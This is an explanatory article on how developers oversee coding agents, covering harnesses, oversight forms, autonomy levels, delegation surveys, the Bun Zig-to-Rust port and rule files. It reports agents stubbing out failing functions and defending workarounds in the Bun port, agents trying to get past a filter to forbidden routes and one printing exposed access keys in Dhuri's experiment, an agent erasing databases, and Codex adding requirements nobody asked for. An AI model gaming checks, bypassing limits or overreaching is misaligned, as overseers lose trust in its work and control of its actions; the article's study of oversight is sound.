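# How developers and coding agents work together: designing and evaluating human oversight in software development

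## Coding agents and the points where people take part

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and work through many steps towards a software goal. Well-known examples are GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Earlier AI tools for programmers suggested the next line of code, whereas an agent takes a request in ordinary language and works on it until it has a finished change or a question for the developer. Use has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

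Human oversight of coding agents is the work people do to keep an agent doing what they want, from setting limits beforehand to reading the finished code. Agents misread requests, make errors with their tools and sometimes do irreversible damage. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, mention deleted files and the databases that an agent from the company Replit erased.

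### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the actions that text calls for and supplies the model's tools, context and permissions. When the model calls for a tool, such as a search through the project's files, the harness runs the search and returns the result to the model. The model may then call for an edit, a command or another search. This loop continues until the model produces a message with no tool call.

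The same model can run in different harnesses. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct, a general-purpose harness, and Claude Code. Claude Code gives the model far more elaborate instructions, including one to keep to-do lists on long tasks. A company can also change which of an agent's actions require permission by altering only the harness.

A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the next one. A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions in the United States from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 3 turns, 15 model calls and 13 tool calls. Users triggered only about 13% of the model calls, and the agent's own loop triggered the rest.

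### One bug, from request to merge

The following case and its numbers are fictional. A web shop has a discount code that should work through 31 May, but on the morning of 31 May the website rejects it. A developer opens a session with a coding agent in the shop's repository, which holds the program's files and their history.

People make some decisions before the session. The repository contains an instruction file for agents, which gives the command for running the tests and puts the payment code off limits. The developer has set the harness so that the agent can read and edit files freely but needs permission to install software or reach the network. She has also decided that this bug is suitable for an agent.

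The developer describes the fault and asks for a fix. The agent searches for where the program handles the discount code, opens three files and finds the cause: the program treats the end date as midnight at the start of 31 May, so the discount code expires a day early. Before editing anything, the agent sends her a short plan and a clarifying question. It asks whether the day should end in the shop's time zone or the customer's, because neither her request nor the repository settles this. She chooses the shop's and deletes one of the plan's steps, which would have rewritten all of the program's date handling.

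The agent edits the faulty comparison, then requests permission to install a time-zone library. Her answer is an action approval, a decision on whether the agent may take a particular step. She refuses because the programming language already includes what the fix needs. Later she notices the agent reformatting unrelated functions in the same file, interrupts it and tells it to undo those changes.

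Next the agent runs the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software behaves as its developers expect. Of 213 tests, 212 pass. The failing test is an old one that passes only if the shop refuses the code on 31 May, which is the bug. The agent corrects the test and finishes with a summary and a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes. The diff covers 14 lines in two files.

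Next, the developer does a code review, reading and checking the resulting change before accepting it. She sees that no test covers the last minute of the day and writes one herself, using the agent only to find the name of a helper function. Then she has the agent open a pull request, which submits the change for review and merging into the project. A colleague reads the diff, asks why the old test changed, and approves. The developer merges the pull request, and the fix becomes part of the shared program.

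A pull request reviewer sees the changed lines of code but not the agent's session. Wu and colleagues separate action approval from code review because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code. Reviewing the pull request carefully therefore cannot make up for approving a harmful action earlier in the session.

### Dividing oversight by time

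A June 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight in developers' sessions with coding agents and classified them by when they occurred.

Advance control consists of the instructions, access limits and settings that a developer puts in place before delegating a task. Examples include the shop's instruction file and a list one participant kept up to date of things the agent must never delete. Some participants spent a lot of time on configuration, while others used the product's defaults.

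In joint planning, the developer and agent draft and correct a plan before the agent writes the code. Participants also broke large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and some wrote the core of a solution themselves for the agent to build on. The researchers at first disagreed over whether to merge joint planning with advance control, but kept them separate because they found that configuring an agent is different work from actively steering it.

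Live monitoring means watching the agent as it works and interrupting or redirecting it, as the developer did when she stopped the reformatting. Participants rarely did this. They discussed after-the-fact review most, which covers reading the diff, running tests and sending work back. They took shortcuts when reviewing, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

The evidence comes from 17 interviews of about an hour each, held in July and August 2025. The researchers, all at Microsoft, recruited participants through professional contacts and asked for further names. They accepted only people who used agents at least weekly for professional work; 12 of the 17 used them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, on separate teams with no shared projects. The researchers had not planned to draw so many from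 their own company, but confidentiality agreements and competition made developers at other firms reluctant to talk.

These interviews can establish that each form of oversight exists and how it looks to experienced users in well-funded firms. How common each form is, how beginners oversee agents, and what people do when they have to watch the cost of each run remain unknown. The interviews also cannot show whether any form catches errors, because nobody counted the errors. The forms are ordered in time partly because the interviewers asked about the periods before, during and after the agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the resulting structure an organising device, although participants separated planning from monitoring without prompting.

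Hardly any of these developers watched the agent as it worked. The researchers suspect this is because the jobs they handed over in production software were mostly small, taking an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. The finding may therefore not apply to longer runs, such as one that takes 40 minutes.

The four forms do not include action approval as a separate category. Like live monitoring, it happens during execution, but the agent initiates it, and a developer can grant permission without having watched the agent work.

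### Dividing oversight by authority

An older approach focuses on who decides, regardless of when. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, whose ten-level scale of automation dealt with the remote control of undersea machines. The scale runs from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. At one of the middle levels, the computer acts once a person approves.

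A single scale does not describe the discount-code session well, because the agent could act freely in some things but not in others. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem in 2000 by splitting automation into four types, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The shop's agent searched the files without supervision, but the developer chose the time zone. The level also varied within the last type, since the agent could make edits freely but needed permission for installations.

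*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. The paper defines the levels by five user roles, ordered from most to least involved.

- Operator: the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest an action but does not take it unless the user agrees.
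- Collaborator: user and agent both plan and both carry out tasks. The user can edit the agent's work directly or take it over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads the planning and execution, and turns to the user for expertise and preferences. The user requests changes by message and may have no way to take over.
- Approver: the agent contacts the user only about obstacles it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or to get a consequential action signed off.
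- Observer: the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Whether the developer is a consultant or an approver depends on how the agent frames a choice. When the agent asked her which time zone should apply, it treated her as a consultant. If it had picked the shop's time zone and asked her to confirm it, she would have been an approver, and if she was inattentive, she could have said yes without noticing that there was a choice to make.

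Feng and colleagues assign a level to an agent as a whole, and an agent at a lower level may still bring obstacles to the user. Applying the roles to individual moments shows how much the developer's authority shifted within one small fix.

| Moment in the bug fix | Form of oversight, by time | User role, by authority |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the instruction file and sets permissions | Advance control | None yet; the settings shape which roles come later |
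| Deletes a step from the plan | Joint planning | Collaborator |
| Answers the time-zone question | Joint planning | Consultant |
| Refuses the library | None of its own | Approver |
| Leaves the agent to run the tests | None | Close to observer |
| Stops the reformatting | Live monitoring | Consultant |
| Writes the missing test herself | After-the-fact review | Operator |
| A colleague reads the pull request | After-the-fact review | None |

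The developer only roughly matches the observer role, because a strict observer cannot redirect the agent and this developer could have interrupted at any moment. The colleague has no role because Feng et al. define the user as whoever issues the initial request. Their scheme therefore leaves out a second reviewer, a check that many software teams depend on. The division by time leaves out who had the final say, so a team needs both schemes to describe its own arrangement.

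The five roles come from a conceptual essay, which illustrates them with an agent researching an economics report and does not test them on users. Wu and colleagues tried the roles in a draft of their survey. Three pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the final questionnaire used a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Their difficulty suggests, though from a very small sample, that the roles are more useful to designers than as survey options. The names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares them with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. A consultant on that scale is an AI that acts only when a person invokes it, nearly the opposite of an agent that leads the work and consults its user.

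### Longer runs and the move from writing to checking

Most turns are still short, but the longest have grown longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median turn in Claude Code at about 45 seconds, and the median in the Copilot data from June was 63 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat from mid-January. In the Copilot data, one turn in ten lasted more than six and a half minutes. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a single run of about 25 hours, in which Codex built a design tool from an empty repository and generated about 30,000 lines of code, but presents it as an experiment and not as normal production use.

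An agent's running time differs from the size of its task. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of sampled Codex users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and the sample was a random 0.1% of individual users who had agreed to let their queries be used for training.

Even a short turn leaves the developer with little to write and a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one prompt set off around ten actions on average and that the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. People still made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it.

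Microsoft, which sells coding agents, describes the same change in terms of the unit of work a person approves. When a tool suggests code line by line, the developer writes the code. When it drafts a whole feature, the developer edits and judges the draft. When an agent takes on a whole task, the developer sets the intent and limits and evaluates the result. When several agents share a backlog, the developer chooses the work and decides where to step in. Microsoft offers no measurements for this sequence and advises against treating the stages as a ladder, because work belongs in the earlier stages unless it has a clear specification and a way for agents to check themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the resulting role "developer-manager".

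Coding agents now sometimes run with no developer present. AI Central's *Building Around the Builders* describes Routines, a Claude Code feature that starts a session on a schedule or in response to an event in the repository, such as a new pull request. If the discount-code fix ran that way overnight, nobody would be there to choose the time zone or refuse the library. The developer would take part beforehand, through her instruction file and permission settings, and in the morning, when she read the pull request.

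## Deciding which work to hand over, share or keep

A collaboration pattern is a fixed division of decisions, work and checks between a developer and an agent. Developers choose one before they delegate, and often switch to another partway through a task, as the developer with the discount-code bug did when she wrote the missing test herself.

### Five ways to divide the work

The examples here are fictional. The same web shop now wants to sell gift cards.

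The agent can explain existing code while the developer writes the changes. For example, she asks where the program calculates an order's total and what else depends on that calculation. The agent searches the repository and answers with file names and line numbers. She opens those files to check the answer, then writes the change. She may come back with an error message, or have the agent save the finished change as a commit, an entry in the project's history. She has to do all the writing, but she ends up knowing the code. The main danger is that the agent's explanation is plausible but wrong, so she asks for line numbers to check it against the code.

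A developer can write the core of a feature herself and have the agent complete the rest. For example, she writes the function that deducts money from a gift card, including what happens when two orders use the same card at once. She then tells the agent to add the web form, the confirmation email and the remaining tests without changing her function. When she reads the diff, she checks whether the agent changed the core or worked around it, for instance by calculating the balance a second time in the email.

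A developer and a coding agent can take turns working in small steps. They agree on a step that the developer can check within a few minutes, such as storing a card's balance. One of them writes the code, the agent runs the tests, and the developer reads the result before choosing the next step. If a step goes wrong, they undo only that step. This requires the developer's attention for the whole session.

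The agent can write the code and the human can review it. The developer writes down the required result, the limits and the checks the change must pass, and then does something else. She comes back to a finished diff, which she accepts, sends back or throws away. If the agent misunderstood her at the start, it has built everything on that misunderstanding by the time she sees the diff. Vibe coding is the extreme form, in which the developer leaves nearly all the code to the agent.

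One person can direct many agents. She splits a large job into parts that agents can do independently, gives groups of agents separate copies of the files, has other agents check the results, and reads samples herself. When the same mistake keeps appearing, she corrects the agents' shared instructions, because correcting each instance by hand would take too long. A wrong instruction does more damage in this pattern than in any other, since every agent follows it.

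### Matching the pattern to the task

Four properties of a task help with the choice.

The clearer the goal, the more of the work a developer can hand over at once. If she will only recognise the right result when she sees it, she needs small steps or a rough version to react to.

Automatic checks include tests, comparison with an older version, and the compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects many kinds of error. Without these checks, a developer can responsibly accept only as much agent-written code as she has time to read.

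The harm a mistake does depends on how easily the developer can reverse it. Undoing a bad commit takes her seconds, but she cannot recall a published password or a wrong payment.

Familiarity with the code can favor either handing a change over or keeping it. A developer who knows the code reviews changes to it faster and notices more, but she would also make the change faster herself.

The table applies these properties to five kinds of work. The last column is inferred from them, because none of the studies below compared different patterns on the same tasks.

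| Work | Goal | Automatic checks | Undoing a mistake | Knowledge of the code | Pattern to start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Often vague | Few needed | Easy, throw it away | Little needed | Agent implements, human tries it out |
| Change to legacy code | Clear request, unwritten requirements | Often few tests | Hard once data or other programs depend on it | Often low | Agent explains, human codes or takes small steps |
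| Tests and documentation | Mostly clear | Tests run but may check the wrong thing; documentation needs a reader | Easy | Some needed | Agent implements, human reviews |
| Security work | Hard to state in full | Scanners find only some faults | Often impossible after a leak | Much needed | Human writes the core, or small steps |
| Large translation | Very clear, since the program should behave as before | Strong if the old tests can run on the new program | Easy until release | Much needed, in at least one person | One person directs many agents |

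Delegating a prototype to an agent is safe only until customers start using it. Its mistakes are then no longer easy to undo, and it needs the checks that everyone skipped.

Legacy code is old code that a business still relies on, often after the people who wrote it have left. A strange-looking line may handle one customer's oddly formatted data, and neither the agent nor a developer new to the code can tell this from the request. An agent can help by tracing what depends on the line before anyone changes it.

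An agent that misunderstood the task can write tests with the same misunderstanding, and they will pass, so the fact that a computer can run tests is not enough reason to delegate writing them. A developer can check a test by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the test fails. No such check covers everything in security work, because a program can pass every test and still be open to an attack nobody thought to test for.

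### Translating Bun with 64 agents

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used coding agents to translate Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he directed about 64 agents at the busiest times and merged the result after 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the change added just over a million lines. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

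Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the agent how to express Zig's constructs in Rust. The agent turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each data field in the program had to stay in memory, and Sumner read over their conclusions as well as the guide. He then tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and one applied the corrections. The reviewing agents did not see the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

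None of this code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents used the list as their work queue. Once the program compiled, they moved on to failing tests. Bun's team had written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

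Sumner had to fix the procedure along the way. About two minutes into the full run, agents working on the same copy of the files began using commands that set aside or erased one another's changes, so he banned those commands and split the agents across four copies. When he later asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and some wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within a few hours.

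The project was favourable on all four properties. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests could check much of it. Merging the port did not release it, so ordinary users stayed on the Zig version while the team kept testing. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. A company with a program of the same size but few tests could use as many agents and still have no good way to tell when the work was finished.

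Sumner lists 19 known regressions (faults in features that had worked before) that these checks missed, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the agents put a necessary operation inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of automated security review and began feeding random input to every parser, the parts of Bun that read code and data files. That had led to about 15 further pull requests by July.

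Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. No such team attempted the work, so the saving is his estimate. Simon Willison (2026) checked another claim, that Claude Code already ran on the port, and found an unreleased Bun version number in his own installation. This is evidence that Anthropic was already using the port, but we can infer little from it about how many faults remain.

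### How much autonomy developers grant

Most work is less clear-cut than the Bun port, and developers may divide it between themselves and agents as much by habit as by what the work is like. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how independently they let agents work.

The researchers screened 583 submissions to get 203 usable responses. They received 492 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 91 through Prolific, a paid study site they used to reach developers outside North America. They offered $6 for a valid response. They first removed 122 submissions, mostly because they were incomplete, duplicated or failed attention checks; in five, the respondent had identified as a bot or language model. The remaining responses from the LinkedIn channel fell into a fast group and a slow group by completion time, and the researchers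 dropped the 251 that took less than 13 minutes. They then examined 38 suspicious responses by hand and excluded seven, including one with a written answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

The time limit alone removed two-thirds of the LinkedIn-channel responses that had passed the earlier checks. It may have excluded some honest people who answered quickly, but it removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups. Participants in the final sample had used agents for a median of 12 months, and 64% lived in the United States. The researchers do not claim that the sample represents developers in general.

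In the survey, 59% of respondents worked without an agent when doing the task themselves was faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task. 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

For work they delegated, respondents rated the agent's autonomy in 11 activities from 1 to 5, with 5 the most independent. For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. This order fits the table above fairly well. But respondents disagreed a great deal about each activity. For example, 12% closely supervised agents' testing, and 13% let agents plan independently.

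Wu and colleagues modeled each rating as the sum of an overall average, the developer's general tendency to give high or low ratings, the activity's general tendency to receive them, and a remainder. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 32.7%), differences between activities for 2.1% (0.4 to 4.8%), and the remainder for 70.3%. A second model, which did not assume that the points on the rating scale were equally spaced, gave nearly the same split between developers and activities.

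It would be easy to read the 2.1% as proof that tasks hardly matter. An invented example with two developers shows why it isn't.

| | Testing | Planning | Developer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Activity's average | 3 | 3 | |

Ana and Ben both decide entirely by activity, but in opposite ways. Their averages are equal and so are the activities' averages, so the model would put all the variation in the remainder. The 2.1% covers only the differences between activities after averaging across developers. In the real data, the 70.3% remainder may include differences among many people like Ana and Ben, who know different codebases or work in firms with different rules. It also includes measurement error, such as a respondent hesitating between 3 and 4. Each person rated each activity only once, so nobody can tell how much of the remainder comes from each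 source.

The activities are also broad. Respondents had to give a single rating to "testing", which covers tests for both throwaway scripts and payment code. A study of whether tasks matter would ask the same developers about several specific jobs, vary how clear and reversible those jobs are, and repeat some questions.

This result makes a uniform team practice unlikely to arise by itself. Two colleagues with the same task may give an agent very different amounts of freedom. Wu and colleagues suggest that the products may encourage these differences, because with many agents a developer chooses one set of permissions that covers everything in a session or project, whether the agent is writing tests or planning.

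An earlier survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, summarised by Wu and colleagues, asked 448 Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They would accept less when they were responsible for the outcome and more when a task was demanding. Those with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk would accept more in general. Task and person both mattered, which seems to conflict with the 2.1%. But Choudhuri and colleagues asked what developers would accept, while Wu and colleagues asked what they actually grant, and convenience may affect what developers grant more than what they say they would accept. Responsibility and difficulty are also closer than labels such as "documentation" to the properties that should affect delegation.

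### Roles in 2025 and 2026

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines how the division of work is changing, starting from the 2025 writings of four well-known early adopters. The four left a lot of implementation to agents but kept the decisions about requirements, architecture and quality. All held themselves responsible for the result, whoever had written the code.

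The researchers turned these views into predictions and tested them in a survey between 4 August and 15 September 2026. They recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn groups and kept 242 of the 413 responses, including 171 from people who used coding agents at least monthly. Respondents said who should do each of 19 activities, with answers ranging from the human alone to the agent alone. The table shows the agent users' answers for seven of these activities.

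| Activity | Only or mainly the human | Both about equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding when and why to clean up code | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
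| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

Most of the predictions held. Two activities, judging which information matters and splitting up the work, had moved from human to shared. Ververs and colleagues connect this with agents getting better at planning and managing their own context.

The researchers applied the label "shared" when the average answer was near the middle of the scale, so it doesn't necessarily mean that most people wanted an equal split. Only 26% said that human and agent should judge the relevant information about equally. More people wanted one side to do most of it, but they disagreed about which side. The disagreement was even clearer for reviewing a change, where 36% wanted the human to do most of the work and 36% wanted the agent to. A team could include people with both views and not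 notice until a change went unreviewed because everyone thought it was somebody else's job.

The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is also loose, because it sets four experts' accounts of their own work beside the opinions of a different, much larger group about who should do what. Of the respondents who gave a country, 63% worked in Germany, although the answers from Germany were close to everyone else's. People who did not use agents would keep far more work for humans, and only 38% of them would leave prototypes mainly to an agent. Almost all users and non-users agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes.

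Ververs and colleagues also described two ways of working with an agent and asked respondents which they would want and when. In the first, the developer and agent divide the work cleanly, and the developer is free while the agent works and then inspects the results. In the second, they work together, which takes the developer's continuous attention but gives them a good grasp of the result. Most respondents described a mixture, with some steps for the human, some for the agent and some for both.

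### Cost and security in recorded sessions

Surveys depend on what developers remember and are willing to report. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings of developers' sessions with coding agents. The developers installed a free tool from the company Entire that records agent sessions, stores them with the project's code, and tracks whether the human or the agent wrote each committed line. The researchers gather these records from public GitHub repositories. Version 2 of the dataset, from September 2026, has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories. Around 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

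Baumann and colleagues sorted the sessions by the agent's share of the committed lines.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed lines written by the agent | None | Some, but under 99% | At least 99% |
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
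| Security findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Human-only sessions cost money because developers still used the agent in them, for instance to explain code or find a bug. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. The number of repositories more than tripled after the first release in April, so newcomers with different habits may account for part of the rise.

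The security figures come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with vulnerabilities. The researchers ran it on each repository before and after every commit and counted the new findings in the files the commit changed. Vibe-coded commits introduced nearly four times as many findings per line as human-only commits.

These numbers don't show that a developer would save two-thirds of the cost by writing part of the code herself, partly because the researchers divided the agent's cost by all committed lines, including those the human wrote. Suppose an agent writes 50 lines for $1. If the developer commits only those, the cost is $2 per 100 lines. If she adds 50 of her own, it falls to $1 per 100 lines, although the agent did the same work for the same money, because her lines are counted and her labour is not. The time figures also leave out any coding developers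 did before or after the session.

The three modes also describe how a session ended, which may differ from the pattern the developer chose at the start. If a developer hands over a whole feature, finds it broken and rewrites a third of it, the session counts as collaborative. If the developer discards all the agent's code and starts again, it counts as human-only.

Vibe coding may also cost more because people use it for projects that need many attempts or that they don't know how to write themselves. It still cost more when Baumann and colleagues adjusted the comparison for what users asked for and the type of repository. But those categories are coarse, and the adjustment does not account for the task's difficulty or the user's skill.

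The security comparison also has problems. A Semgrep finding is a warning, and nobody confirmed that each one was a real vulnerability. A single rule, which produced 33% of all the findings, flags automated GitHub jobs that refer to outside code by a label its owner can later move to different code. Someone setting up such jobs will trigger the rule far more often than someone fixing a web page. The overall rate was 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, very close to the human-only rate, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits contributed a few percent of the added lines. The other commits must therefore have been far larger, and very large commits often consist of copied or generated files, which would lower their rate per line.

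The tool stores no record when a user abandons the agent's work entirely, so the dataset also leaves out some of the worst failures. The researchers could match cost and time to committed lines in only 47.7% of sessions, and about 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own repository. Measuring a pattern's effect would require assigning patterns at random to comparable tasks. Without such an experiment, the security figures are a good reason to scan vibe-coded changes before release, but they can't reliably predict what would have happened under another pattern.

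### Estimating whether delegation pays

A developer can still make a rough estimate for a task of her own. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. She could do the job alone in 60 minutes. Delegating it takes 10 minutes to specify and 15 to review, and there is a 0.3 probability that she must spend another 40 minutes on repairs. Her expected time is

10 + 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 37 minutes.

That average is 23 minutes less than doing it alone. Seven times in ten she spends 25 minutes, and the other three times she spends 65, which is five minutes more than she would have spent without the agent.

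Now the task is in unfamiliar legacy code. Specifying it still takes 10 minutes, but reviewing the result takes 35, and the probability of a 70-minute repair is 0.5.

10 + 35 + 0.5 × 70 = 80 minutes.

Delegation is now slower than 60 minutes of solo work. In the first case, it would have saved time as long as the probability of repair stayed below 87.5%, but in the legacy code it saves time only if that probability is below about 21%.

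The comparison assumes that she could do the legacy task alone in an hour. If she has never seen the code, she may need 90 minutes, in which case delegating is again faster. Solo work also teaches her the code, which half of Wu and colleagues' respondents gave as a reason for not delegating. If it cuts her review time from 35 minutes to 15, she saves 20 minutes on every later task.

So far the calculation assumes that she finds every mistake. An escaped fault is an error that passes every check and reaches the accepted code, like the 19 regressions in Bun. Suppose that one escapes in 5% of delegated tasks and in 2% of those she does alone, and that each takes 300 minutes to trace and fix. For the first task, delegation now takes 37 + 0.05 × 300 = 52 minutes on average and solo work takes 60 + 0.02 × 300 = 66, so she should still delegate. If the code handles payments and an escaped fault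 takes 3,000 minutes to trace and fix, the totals are 187 and 120 minutes, and she should do the task herself. The two options take the same time on average when each fault takes about 767 minutes, or nearly 13 hours.

The same calculation applies to review time. Cutting a review from 15 minutes to 5 saves her 10 minutes. If an escaped fault takes 300 minutes to deal with, that saving is lost once the shorter review raises the escape rate by more than 3.3 percentage points. If the fault takes 3,000 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.33 percentage points.

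## Setting limits and agreeing a plan before the agent starts

In the estimates above, the developer has ten minutes to specify a task. Correcting a misunderstanding takes the least work at that point, because the agent has not yet written any code. The steps below start with settings that apply to every task in a repository and end with decisions about a single task.

| Step | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
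|---|---|---|
| 1. Write standing instructions for the repository | Repeated mistakes about commands and conventions | The agent disregarding or misreading an instruction |
| 2. Restrict files, commands and network access | Any action the restriction covers | Harm within the permitted area, or by a route nobody thought to close |
| 3. State acceptance conditions | Developer and agent having different ideas of "finished" | Faults that no condition covers |
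| 4. Have the agent explore without editing | Changes based on a guess about the code | A plausible but wrong account of the code |
| 5. Correct the agent's plan | A wrong approach, or work nobody wanted | Problems that appear only when the code runs |
| 6. Split the work | A long run built on an early mistake | Faults between pieces that each work alone |

The developer lets the agent make changes only after these steps, and at first only for the first piece. A small fix such as the discount-code bug also needs the first two steps, but she takes those only once per repository. A sentence or two is enough for the remaining steps.

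### Instructions and access limits

An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is plain text that the harness passes to the model at the start of a session. The model may follow, misread or disregard the instructions in it. The harness or the operating system enforces an access limit by checking each action and blocking forbidden ones, whatever the model outputs.

In the fictional web shop, the instruction file puts the payment code off limits, but the harness lets the agent edit every file, so nothing enforces the rule. To enforce it, the developer would have to deny the agent write access to the payment folder. If she blocks only the harness's editing tool, the agent can still change a payment file by running a script. It is safer to run the agent in a container, an isolated environment, with the payment files set to read-only.

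In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested instructions and limits together in October 2026, using small repositories in which the easiest way to finish a job was forbidden. In some, the approved service refused the agent's request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have worked. Three agents worked on these tasks with their vendors' permission prompts switched off. In some runs, a filter that used no language model blocked forbidden requests before they reached the service.

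Agents tried to get past the filter in 5 of 90 runs, three without a rules file and two with one, and the filter stopped every request. Another 45 runs had no filter and only a neutral file without rules, and in seven of those, forbidden requests reached the service, which was a harmless stand-in. Because of an error in his script, Dhuri never ran the rules file without the filter on these tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether written rules alone would have kept agents away from the forbidden routes.

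The filter worked because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance, which a team cannot always do. Mistakes in setup can also defeat access limits. Dhuri accidentally left the access keys of four AI companies where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four. Before relying on a limit, a developer can start a session and try to get past the limit herself.

Agents can also cause problems by following instructions. In another part of the experiment, four agents wrote ordinary features with and without a 278-word rules file. One rule required a unique key on any request that might be sent twice, so that a repeated payment would be charged only once. Another told the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. With the file, three agents' scores barely changed, but Codex also required the key in places the task had not mentioned, and its pass rate on Dhuri's hidden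 tests fell from 99% to 68%. Codex's reading was defensible because the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. Each agent ran each task only once, and the hidden tests reflected Dhuri's own reading of the rules. A team can avoid such conflicts by writing down which rule takes precedence.

### What developers put in rule files

*From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analyses 91 files of rules that software engineers had written for a coding agent, and groups the rules into four expectations and 15 behaviours. The researchers work at Google and describe the engineers' employer only as a global technology company.

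| Expectation | Behaviours | Example of a rule, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Adhere to standards and processes | Follow best practices; follow project workflows and conventions | Keep one folder per feature |
| Ensure code quality and reliability | Keep to the code style; write readable, maintainable code; build robust, fast software | Put the style of the surrounding code before general style guides |
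| Solve problems effectively | Understand the project first; validate work; work in increments; keep to the task; infer intent from context; learn from examples | Make the smallest possible change, then run the tests |
| Collaborate with the user | Communicate effectively; seek help; plan jointly and weigh trade-offs; learn from feedback | Offer two to four suggested answers with each question |

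Two of the researchers developed the categories by reading 15 of the files, and a language model then labelled the rest. On five files they checked, 94% of the model's labels were correct, and it applied 91% of the labels it should have. The taxonomy shows what kinds of rules people write, but not how common each kind is.

Some of the rules are in tension. Engineers told agents to change nothing outside the task, but some also wanted an agent to work out what a test should do from its name alone. Dong and colleagues interpreted this as engineers wanting agents to use judgment within set limits. The categories come from professional work on existing products, and the researchers found that expectations could change when people build quick prototypes.

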